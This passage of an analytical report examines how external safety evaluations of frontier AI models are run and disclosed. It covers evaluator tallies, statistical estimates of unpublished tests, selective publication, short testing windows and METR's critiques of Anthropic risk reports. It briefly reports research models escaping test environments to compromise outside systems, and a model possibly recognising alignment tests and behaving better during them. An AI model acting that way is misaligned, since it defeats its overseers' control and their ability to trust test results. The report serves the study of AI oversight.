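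METR also says that xAI has provided access and free use of its models, but the list has no report on an xAI model. METR may have done an evaluation it can't discuss. But it also uses such access for research and engineering, so there may be no missing report.

Combining several lists of evaluators can lead to counting the same one twice, because some have changed their names. Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, and the Future of Life Institute lists it among GPT-5's testers under the old name. METR began as ARC Evals, and both government institutes have also changed their names.

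### Tallies from what developers disclose

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a comparison of eight developers, using one recent model from each. It based its entries on public documents and the companies' answers to its survey.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators disclosed | What evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo | Their own report, after company review and possible redaction |
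| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, all named | Independent tests of the released model freely; tests done before release only with approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Some, unnamed | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Some, unnamed | Their own report, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT | Their own report after release, without company approval |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | Not stated |
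| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | Not stated |

Five of the eight developers reported outside testing, and three named at least one evaluator. The evaluators named for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 represent 11 engagements, if each worked under its own agreement. Nine of these were for OpenAI, but the count is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. One of the nine was with Microsoft's red team, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Another was with Gray Swan's arena, a platform where many people compete to break a model's safeguards.

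Z.ai's work with CAICT is harder to count because the survey answer mentions evaluations of "general safety issues" without making clear which model they covered. Google and xAI must each have had at least one engagement, and could have had a dozen.

The publication column depends largely on what the companies said about themselves. An evaluator with permission to publish may still not do so because it lacks time or doesn't want to annoy a client. Z.ai described the most generous terms in the table, but its most prominent tester is a state body that may have its own reasons not to publish.

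*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides a larger tally, tracing every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or slightly more than two per card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

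The 166 evaluations are not necessarily 166 separate engagements. If one evaluator runs several tests on a model, the card may list each of them. A developer that summarizes the work of five outside groups in one paragraph might add only one evaluation to the total, and a developer that leaves an evaluator out adds none for that evaluator. The share of internal evaluations could also be misleading, because developers can describe all their own tests but may need an evaluator's consent to describe an outside one.

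In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors counted 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, or more than ten a month. But the total includes academic work, and Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators have only the access of an ordinary user. Many of the reports probably involved no NDA and no contact with the developer, so the total could grow quickly even if developers stopped sharing unreleased models.

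The 449 reports contained 1,120 separate findings. Casper and colleagues classed 211 of them as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

Some of those companies may have responded in private. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company had announced and explicitly linked to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed the problem would look the same as one that ignored it, so the authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. The public can therefore miss both what the evaluator found and what the developer did about it.

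### What governments have tested and published

Government institutes publish totals for their evaluation work, which private evaluators seldom do. The gap between these totals and the number of public reports is the most direct evidence that many evaluations remain unpublished.

The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, slightly over one a month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Not all of these tests took place before release. Some of the report's charts include models from 2022, and the institute didn't begin testing until November 2023, so it must have tested those models after their release. It also studied open-weight models, for which it would not have needed the developer's help.

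The report was the institute's first public analysis of the trends it had seen. It pools results because its purpose is to show how fast AI is progressing, not to compare companies. For example, success rates in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Policymakers can learn a lot from that increase without knowing which models were tested.

The lack of model names matters more for safeguard results. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that one took experts 40 times as much effort to break. Without the names, a customer choosing between models can't tell from these results which one was easier to break or whether it is still on sale.

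Pooling also doesn't make every test public. The institute says its published results don't reflect all of its methods and may not include all recent models. It withholds details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

The institute does publish on individual models, as it did for GPT-5.5. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint reports on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1. But reports on named models seem to cover only a small share of the 30 or more systems. For most of the others, the public sees at most an anonymous data point in a trend line.

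The American total is larger but vaguer. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations as of May 5, 2026, including tests before release, assessments of models already on the market and other research. NIST did not give a number of published reports for comparison. CAISI's published work on named models includes the two joint reports and a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the comparison combined nine public benchmarks with PortBench, an internal test in which a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

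DeepSeek had made the model's weights public, so CAISI could have run that comparison without signing any agreement. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much CAISI reveals about models it receives in confidence, often with safeguards reduced or removed.

NIST's reference to state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased" is more informative, because the plural means CAISI had evaluated at least two systems that were not publicly available at the time. A count based on launches would therefore have been too low. The reference doesn't prove that the models' existence was secret, since Mythos was also unreleased that spring and people had been discussing it for weeks.

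The British and American totals can't be added to get 70, because one counts systems and the other counts evaluations, and two evaluations might concern the same system. A combined total of models tested would also count some models twice, since both institutes have tested o1 and GPT-5. Counting those models twice would be correct in a total of engagements, but that total would have to exclude tests done without any agreement.

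The gap between what CAISI tests and what it publishes has probably grown since May 2026. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November the Associated Press had also reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking for an explanation in August.

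The center has also changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

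NDAs may have little to do with why these evaluations go unpublished. The government could withhold a favourable CAISI report even if the developer were happy for it to be published. A rise in the number of unpublished American evaluations after the spring of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what developers' contracts forbid. Britain's institute is a better guide to those contracts because it has continued to publish.

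The terms of American testing are also hard to find. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not made it public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to hand over key documents anyway.

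## Estimating the number of undisclosed evaluations

The number of evaluations the public knows about depends on how many took place and what share of them someone disclosed:

disclosed engagements = total engagements × disclosure rate

An engagement counts as disclosed here if a public source identifies both the evaluator and the model. Google has said that external testers evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro but has not named them, so those engagements count as undisclosed.

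A public count of evaluations gives only a minimum for the total unless we know what share was disclosed. METR's partnership reports represent 15 engagements. METR would have done 20 in all if it disclosed three-quarters of them, and 60 if it disclosed a quarter.

Trends in disclosed evaluations are just as ambiguous. If a developer discloses ten engagements one year and twenty the next, it may have doubled its outside testing, or it may have done the same amount and disclosed twice as much of it. Similarly, CAISI reportedly stopped publishing in 2026 but may have continued to test as many models as before.

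### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 50 fish, and ten have marks. Since one in five fish in the second catch had a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500.

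For evaluations, the first catch would be the engagements that developers name in system cards (list A), and the second would be those that evaluators report themselves (list B). The share of B that also appears on A serves as an estimate of the share of all engagements that appear on A. This gives:

estimated total = A × B ÷ overlap

The formula works only if appearing on one list does not affect an engagement's chance of appearing on the other. That is unlikely here, because the same contract often influences whether an engagement appears on each list.

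An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Forty engagements have open contracts, and each has a 0.9 probability of appearing on A and 0.6 of appearing on B. Forty more have restrictive contracts, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05. On average, the lists would look like this:

| Contract (invented figures) | Engagements | On A | On B | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 36 | 24 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
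| Restrictive | 40 | 12 | 2 | 0.6 | 26.6 |
| All | 80 | 48 | 26 | 22.2 | 28.2 |

The formula gives 48 × 26 ÷ 22.2, or about 56, when the true total is 80. The two lists together contain about 52 different engagements, so the estimate accounts for only four of the 28 missing from them. An analyst would conclude that about 92% of engagements are publicly known, but the real figure is 65%.

The error arises because B consists almost entirely of engagements with open contracts, and developers nearly always name those engagements in system cards too. About 85% of B appears on A, so the analyst infers that A contains 85% of all engagements, when it actually contains 60%. The lists are independent within each type of contract, so the error comes entirely from pooling the types.

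Some engagements have no chance of appearing on either list, perhaps because the contract forbids both sides from mentioning the work or because the developer cancelled the model. Adding 20 of these to the example would raise the true total to 100 but leave both lists unchanged, so the estimate would still be 56. Adding 2,000 would also leave the lists unchanged, so no analysis of the two lists can determine how many such engagements there are.

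### How the lists depend on each other

Public health researchers have the same difficulty when they use capture–recapture to estimate how many cases official registers have missed. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed studies that combined hospital records with other sources, such as mandatory disease reports. The doctors who code diagnoses in the hospital records often also have to notify the other registers, so a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. This positive dependence makes the estimate too low. Developers are in a similar position to those doctors because they write the system card and often decide whether the evaluator may publish.

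The link can also be less direct. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway. When the police and the labour inspectorate hear of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably also hears about it and records it as work-related. A model launch could connect the two lists of evaluations in a similar way, because it prompts the developer to publish a system card and makes it easier for evaluators to discuss their tests.

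Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. A developer might leave a test out of its system card because the evaluator is about to publish a full report, or an evaluator might not write a report because the card already has a good summary. Failing to match entries also raises the estimate, such as when an analyst doesn't realise that Pattern Labs and Irregular are the same company. Two missed matches would raise the estimate in the invented example from 56 to about 62, which is closer to the truth only because one error partly cancels another.

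Sometimes entries from one list are added directly to the other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compared this to netting some fish, setting a few aside and adding them to the second catch. They simulated a population of 200,000 people in which one source referred some people to another. A model that treated the sources as independent estimated only 154,400.

OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-5 show how this could happen with evaluations. OpenAI named nine outside testers and gave examples of published reports from two of them. With the nine testers as A and the two reports as B, the formula gives 9 × 2 ÷ 2 = 9, which would mean no engagement was missing. But OpenAI chose its examples from the testers it had named, so both reports were certain to match testers in A and provide no information about testers OpenAI didn't name.

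### More lists and better models

Adding lists, such as developers' survey answers, may not solve the problem, but the French review strongly recommends using at least three lists because researchers can't check whether two are independent without a third.

Jones and colleagues found that estimates of a population's size from three lists can vary widely depending on the model. They estimated how many people in England used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10 from records of drug treatment, arrests for possession, and probation. These records contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but made different assumptions about how the lists were related. Their estimates of the total were 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000.

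The usual rule for choosing among such models would have selected one that estimated 927,000, a figure that experts considered infeasible. When Jones and colleagues included prison records as a fourth list, the best-fitting model's estimate rose to 1.6 million. They recommend thinking carefully about how people move between the sources instead of relying on how well a model fits.

A good fit can't settle the matter because it concerns only the people who appear on at least one list. According to *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), every estimate made with this method needs an untestable assumption about how the people on the lists relate to those who are missing. The paper advises researchers not to produce an estimate if they can't find an appropriate assumption.

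*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops estimates that assume two lists are independent among cases with the same known characteristics, even if they are not independent overall. This assumption would suit lists that cover different regions, for example, if researchers knew where each person lived.

In the invented example, the relevant characteristic is the type of contract. Estimating each type separately gives 36 × 24 ÷ 21.6 = 40 engagements under open contracts and 12 × 2 ÷ 0.6 = 40 under restrictive ones, for the correct total of 80. But an analyst would have to know which type of contract covered each engagement, and few of these contracts are public.

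The restrictive group would also be hard to estimate even if the contracts were public. Its expected overlap is 0.6, but the actual overlap must be a whole number. It has about a 55% chance of being zero, in which case the formula gives no estimate. If one engagement appeared on both lists and the lists were otherwise of average length, the estimate for this group would be 24 instead of 40. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* had a milder version of this problem. Its three sources overlapped relatively little, which may explain its wide confidence interval.

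Existing tallies are poor substitutes for lists A and B. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found about 166 external evaluations in system cards, and Stephen Casper and colleagues at the Belfer Center found 449 published reports. Neither tally counts engagements, so someone would have to convert both to lists of engagements and match the entries before using the formula.

Even then, a small overlap would not necessarily mean that many evaluations were hidden. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,955 results from 30 organisations. For 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Capture–recapture might produce a very large estimate of hidden tests from such a small overlap, but the organisations may just have chosen different models and benchmarks.

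### Subtracting published results from a stated total

If an institute states how many evaluations it has done, an analyst can subtract those with public results. This assumes that the total and the published results use the same unit and cover the same period, and that the analyst has found every published result.

The UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated over 30 models and shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is good evidence that many of the results were not public.

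Counting the undisclosed evaluations is harder because one report may cover several models. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute published findings on three Anthropic models together: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and an early version of Opus 4.5 tested before its release. If an analyst subtracted this as one report from a total of 30 models, two of the three would be wrongly counted as unpublished. Overlooking a result in a developer's system card would also make the unpublished count too large.

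The remainder would also include models that the institute tested without an agreement with the developer. Suppose it had tested 30 models and published named results for ten, and that eight of the other 20 were open-weight models it had downloaded. A developer's NDA could then explain the missing results for at most 12 of those 20.

Some errors would make the estimate too low. "Over 30" is a minimum, and the institute has continued testing since it published that figure. A total of models would also count any model tested under two agreements only once. But subtracting named reports from the total will probably still overstate the number of confidential engagements, because the total includes so much other work.

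Subtracting disclosed evaluations from the total works less well for CAISI, because NIST doesn't say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations took place before release. Evaluators from across government may also take part in them, so adding another agency's total could count the same work twice. Private evaluators seldom publish a total.

### Limits from staff, time and money

Another approach is to work out how many engagements an evaluator has the capacity to do:

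maximum engagements = staff time × share spent on engagements ÷ staff time per engagement

METR names 25 technical staff on its website. If each works 46 weeks a year, METR has 1,150 person-weeks available. The time each engagement takes is less certain, but METR has given the length of its tests of monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. One person spent three weeks on the Anthropic test, and two people spent three weeks on the OpenAI test. If they worked full time, the tests took three and six person-weeks. Neither test evaluated a new model, so these figures are only a rough guide.

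If METR's technical staff did nothing else, they could complete about 190 engagements a year at six person-weeks each, or about 380 at three. METR's public work gives a much lower minimum for 2026. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that it also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. That makes at least six engagements, or at least four if METR had already seen early versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 while working on the risk report.

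A range from four to 190 is too wide to be very useful. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of its time METR spends on engagements. Between March and June 2026, METR also released software for running evaluations, published research on how well models can control their written reasoning, and studied how far AI is automating software engineering. The upper limit of 190 would fall to 19 if engagements took up a tenth of staff time, or to 48 if they took up a quarter.

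Assuming that staff spend all their time on engagements makes the limit too high, but other assumptions can make it too low. METR can hire more people or bring in collaborators, and some engagements need far less than six person-weeks. UK AISI planned for automated tests that take only a few days. METR's software can run evaluations in the cloud at large scale, which should reduce the work needed for each model.

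Funding is an even rougher guide. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had described three main areas of work that could each make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments are almost five times the combined $15 million, but that doesn't imply five times as many evaluations, because the money also pays for research on autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI is starting to improve itself, and investigating incidents, and METR may spread it over several years.

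An estimate that treats all of this money as spending on evaluations will therefore be too high. However, developers also give METR large amounts of free model use, and leaving this out of the budget could bias the estimate downward.

An evaluator's budget can also grow without an increase in engagements. METR has begun to favour periodic assessments of a whole company over evaluations of a single model at launch. These assessments can involve far more work, so METR could spend much more and test fewer models.

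Apollo's job advertisement is more direct evidence of how often a private evaluator works. It describes a new round of testing every couple of weeks, or about 26 a year. The number of engagements is lower if several rounds test checkpoints of the same model, and may be higher if teams test several models in parallel.

An upper limit for the whole field would require similar figures for every evaluator, including consultancies that also do other work. Leaving out any evaluator could make the limit too low.

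### Which conclusions hold

The evidence of substantial unpublished testing is strongest for the British institute, which has stated a total and said that it shared most of its results privately. This evidence doesn't depend on calculating the exact number of unpublished tests. But it doesn't show that developers' NDAs kept the results unpublished, since the institute may withhold them for security reasons or lack the time to publish them.

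For private evaluators, the public record can establish minimums, such as METR's 15 engagements, but no useful maximum. A capture–recapture estimate from well-matched lists would probably also be too low, because developers strongly influence both system cards and evaluators' reports. It might still be more accurate than a simple count, but only if that influence outweighed the errors that make estimates too high.

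None of these methods gives a disclosure rate for the whole field, so the evidence doesn't show that most external evaluations are secret or that nearly all are public.

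## What confidentiality does to judgements of quality

Readers who knew exactly how many evaluations were secret would still have to decide how far to trust the published ones. Confidentiality makes two problems with the published evaluations harder to detect. First, if developers are more willing to publish favourable results, the public record makes models look safer than evaluators found them to be. Second, if evaluators had too little time or access, a reassuring report is weak evidence of safety even when nobody withheld anything.

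### Selective publication

In a hypothetical example, evaluators test 100 models and find a serious concern in 20 of them. Developers allow evaluators to publish 90% of the reassuring results but only 45% of the worrying ones.

| Result (invented figures) | Evaluations | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Worrying | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| Share that is worrying | 20% | 11% | 58% |

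Someone who read all 81 published reports would find a serious concern in nine of them, or 11%. Of the 19 unpublished evaluations, 11 raised a serious concern, or 58%, which brings the overall rate to 20%. The reader would therefore think serious concerns were about half as common as they are, even if every published report were accurate and about four-fifths of all evaluations were public. A high disclosure rate offers little reassurance if the unpublished results differ this much from the published ones.

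The 11% depends only on the ratio between the two publication rates. If developers published 50% of reassuring results and 25% of worrying ones, 11% of published results would still be worrying. But the unpublished results would then comprise 40 reassuring and 15 worrying ones, so only 27% would be worrying. An unpublished result is therefore a stronger warning sign when developers publish nearly all their reassuring results.

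A reader who knew the ratio could correct for it. In this example, worrying results are half as likely to appear as reassuring ones, so the reader would double the nine to 18, add the 72 reassuring results, and get the true rate of 18 out of 90, or 20%. In practice, only developers and evaluators could know the ratio, and each of them sees only its own cases.

Such a gap can arise without bad faith. A worrying result about biological weapons is more likely than a reassuring one to contain details that could help an attacker. A developer may also want to fix a weakness before anyone describes it in public. Readers who see only the published reports will be misled just as much whatever the motive.

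### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers on why hiding bad news may not work. Their argument applies when sellers can prove the quality of their product to buyers at no cost, and buyers know that the sellers have this information.

Suppose that every AI model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and that each developer knows its own model's score. If customers assume that a model without a published score is average, at 50, every developer with a higher score will publish it. Customers then realise that the remaining models score between 0 and 50, and lower their estimate to 25. Developers with scores above 25 now want to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score has no reason to publish.

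External evaluations don't fit these assumptions well. Publishing a report can harm a developer if it reveals a trade secret, and readers often can't verify a summary in a system card. Most importantly, the public may not know that a result exists.

Ronald Dye studied this last case in 1985. In Dye's model, some firms have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a firm with bad news can hide among them. If only half of the developers in the example have a score, customers' estimate for a model with no published score is about 41. This estimate lies between the average for untested models and the lower average for models whose scores are hidden. Developers with scores below 41 do better by staying silent. If nine in ten developers have a score, the cut-off falls to about 24. A developer whose model scored 30 would therefore hide the result when half of developers have scores,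 but publish it when nine in ten do.

If the earlier example included another 100 models that no outsider had tested, with the same 20% risk of a serious concern, the public would see 119 models without a published result. Eleven of them would have a worrying result that someone withheld, and about 20 would have a serious problem that no outsider had looked for. Together these are 31 of the 119, or 26%, so here too silence barely raises the estimate above the original 20%. If outsiders had evaluated 90% of all models instead of half, the figure would be 44%.

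Announcing that an evaluation took place is therefore informative even if its result stays secret. A reader who learns that one of the 119 silent models was evaluated should raise the estimate for that model from 26% to 58%, and one who learns that it was not should go back to 20%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary, and a detailed report. On these invented numbers, a good deal of the value comes from moving from the first level to the second.

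The effect depends on what readers expect. A missing report means little if developers hardly ever publish results, good or bad. Readers also need to know when to expect a report, since METR has sometimes published months after a launch.

Developers sometimes disclose that there was no external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). People can criticise that decision, but they have no reason to suspect that the trust received an unfavourable review and hid it.

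When a company has disclosed no incidents, outsiders may be unable to tell whether any occurred. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta revealed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gave the companies credit for reporting this, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

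A rule that every evaluation must be announced could discourage developers that expect trouble from inviting an evaluator. METR had to deal with this reluctance in its Frontier Risk Report, the joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let each company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, the published report could have looked the same.

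### How long evaluators had

How much a clean result should reassure a reader depends on how thorough the evaluation was. Suppose that a thorough evaluation catches 90% of serious problems, a rushed one catches 40%, and neither raises false alarms. If a model has a 20% risk of a serious problem, a clean result from the thorough evaluation lowers that risk to about 2%, while one from the rushed evaluation lowers it only to 13%. A reader who can't tell which kind it was, and thinks both equally likely, should estimate the risk at 8%, which is too high if the evaluation was thorough and too low if it was rushed.

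Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often have limited time, access and information, which can make their work less rigorous. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. The table gives the main ones.

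| Model and launch | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
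| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

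Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list, and a human made spot checks and corrections, so it is a guide to the system cards it quotes but can't replace them. The dates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fit METR's own accounts, and the two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. The list leaves out evaluations with no disclosed period, which may have been longer or shorter.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, says that evaluators often need that long for substantially novel systems. No evaluation in the table lasted four weeks. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest, as METR first received the model four weeks before launch.

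UK AISI also had only three working days with Opus 4.6, well short of the one or two weeks it had planned for automated tests with quality checks. It may have saved time by reusing tests from Opus 4.5, which it had examined less than three months earlier. An evaluator who already has the software and a comparison model can learn a lot in three days, but has little time to investigate an unexpected result.

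Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time and decided not to give any formal assessment.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. If the card had only listed Apollo among the testers, many readers would have assumed that Apollo had found nothing wrong. If it had left Apollo out, people who knew about the test might have suspected a bad result. Both conclusions would have been wrong, which is a reason not to treat every missing report as bad news. In real life, some of the unpublished results in the invented example would be evaluations that never reached a conclusion.

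### What evaluation reports leave out

Reports have often omitted testing time and other information that readers need. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, 13 from developers and seven from METR, Apollo or government institutes. The researchers gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered nine subjects.

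| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |
| All subjects | 0.86 |

The two subjects most closely tied to the agreement between developer and evaluator scored lowest. "Access and resources" covers the version of the model, its safeguards, and the time, money and computing power available. Seven reports gave some of this information and none gave it comprehensively. "Integrity" covers how the developer chose the evaluators, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest. The seven outside evaluations scored zero for it. Only three reports scored a point, all from developers, and they mostly disclosed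 details about people hired to provide a human baseline for comparison.

Across all nine subjects, the outside evaluators scored slightly higher than the developers, averaging about 1.0 against 0.8. The evaluators explained their tests reasonably well but said very little about the terms under which they ran them. None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would go out of date, for example after a certain amount of further training.

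These scores measure reporting, so a badly reported evaluation may still have been excellent. The researchers would have given full marks to a report that disclosed and justified having no outside review. They also used a coarse scale and a small sample, and practice has changed since. METR's reports on OpenAI models from GPT-5 onwards disclose the NDA, OpenAI's approval and, usually, the time available.

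NDAs are only one possible cause of the gaps in reporting. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including people who design evaluations and write the reports. Evaluators sometimes left out information about themselves because they were short of time or believed that technical details showed the quality of the work. One said that time and other resources were hard to measure in a chaotic situation. Several described tension between the time an evaluation needs and commercial pressure to release quickly. Fixed reporting templates would help evaluators who forget to include information, but not those whose contract makes its own terms confidential.

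The interviews also suggested that people judge evaluators mostly by informal impressions of their work and reputation. When details of an evaluation are missing, people can rely on an established name instead, which puts new evaluators at a disadvantage and makes rushed work by a well-known evaluator look better than it is.

### Criticism that did come out

Confidential access can also expose weaknesses that outsiders would not have found. For example, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research by Claude Opus 4.6. The public saw only a summary of the employee survey behind that claim. METR also saw the questions, under a mutual NDA, and published several objections to them.

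Employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. The most important question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do. Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

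METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction. METR said that without evidence from elsewhere, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have given some of the problems its most severe rating.

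This review has two versions because Anthropic responded to it before publication. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and Anthropic planned to correct its report. On April 27, METR therefore delivered one review of the report as it stood and another of the report as METR expected it to look after the corrections. METR (2026) published both and advised readers to use the original.

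The updated version drops two objections. One was that Anthropic had counted an employee's missing answer as a "no". The other was that Anthropic's summary slightly overstated a result by leaving out the word "modest" from a question about what the model could do with modest improvements to its tools. METR expected Anthropic to fix both, so the updated version states that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, while the original calls the miscounted answer a significant issue.

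The updated version alone would give readers a better account of Anthropic's final report but a worse idea of how reliable its first drafts are. Private feedback often has this effect, because the developer corrects the mistake and the evidence of it disappears. Publishing both versions preserves that evidence while revealing almost none of the developer's secrets.

METR had already done the same for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, reviewing the February 11 and March 3 versions separately. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and called several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. By contrast, Anthropic's earlier sabotage report and METR's 2025 review of it had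 both gone through several revisions before publication.

Both 2026 reviews came out well after launch, when the model had been in public use for weeks or months without major trouble. Anthropic was therefore letting METR criticise the case for releasing a model that already looked safe, which is easier to accept than a warning just before launch.

### Access and the hope of more access

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators much deeper access to their operations. In response, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make the results useful. Two cases support the distinction in its title. Apollo had access to Opus 4.6 but produced no assessment, and METR had unusually broad access to GPT-5.6 Sol but trusted neither of its two main measurements.

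But good evidence depends on access. METR could not have criticised the wording of Anthropic's survey without reading the questions. Access limits how good the evidence can be, and how close an evaluator gets to that limit depends on its time, its skill and whether it can check what the developer's staff tell it. The public benefits only if the evaluator can then publish. If a developer announces how much access it gave and none of the rest, the public learns little about how safe the model is.

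The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, also warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. An evaluator's name on a system card can reassure customers and politicians even if the evaluator did not have time to find anything.

An evaluator that depends on future invitations also has a reason to be gentle. METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and objected to redactions only if they seemed fairly important. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention each removal. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible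 nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

The four companies had no right to approve the report, so none of this came from a veto. But an evaluator still needs to get on with developers that can't block its reports. METR stands by its conclusions, and an editor might well have cut a weak and marginal claim anyway, though a reader choosing between the four companies' products would have liked the comparisons.

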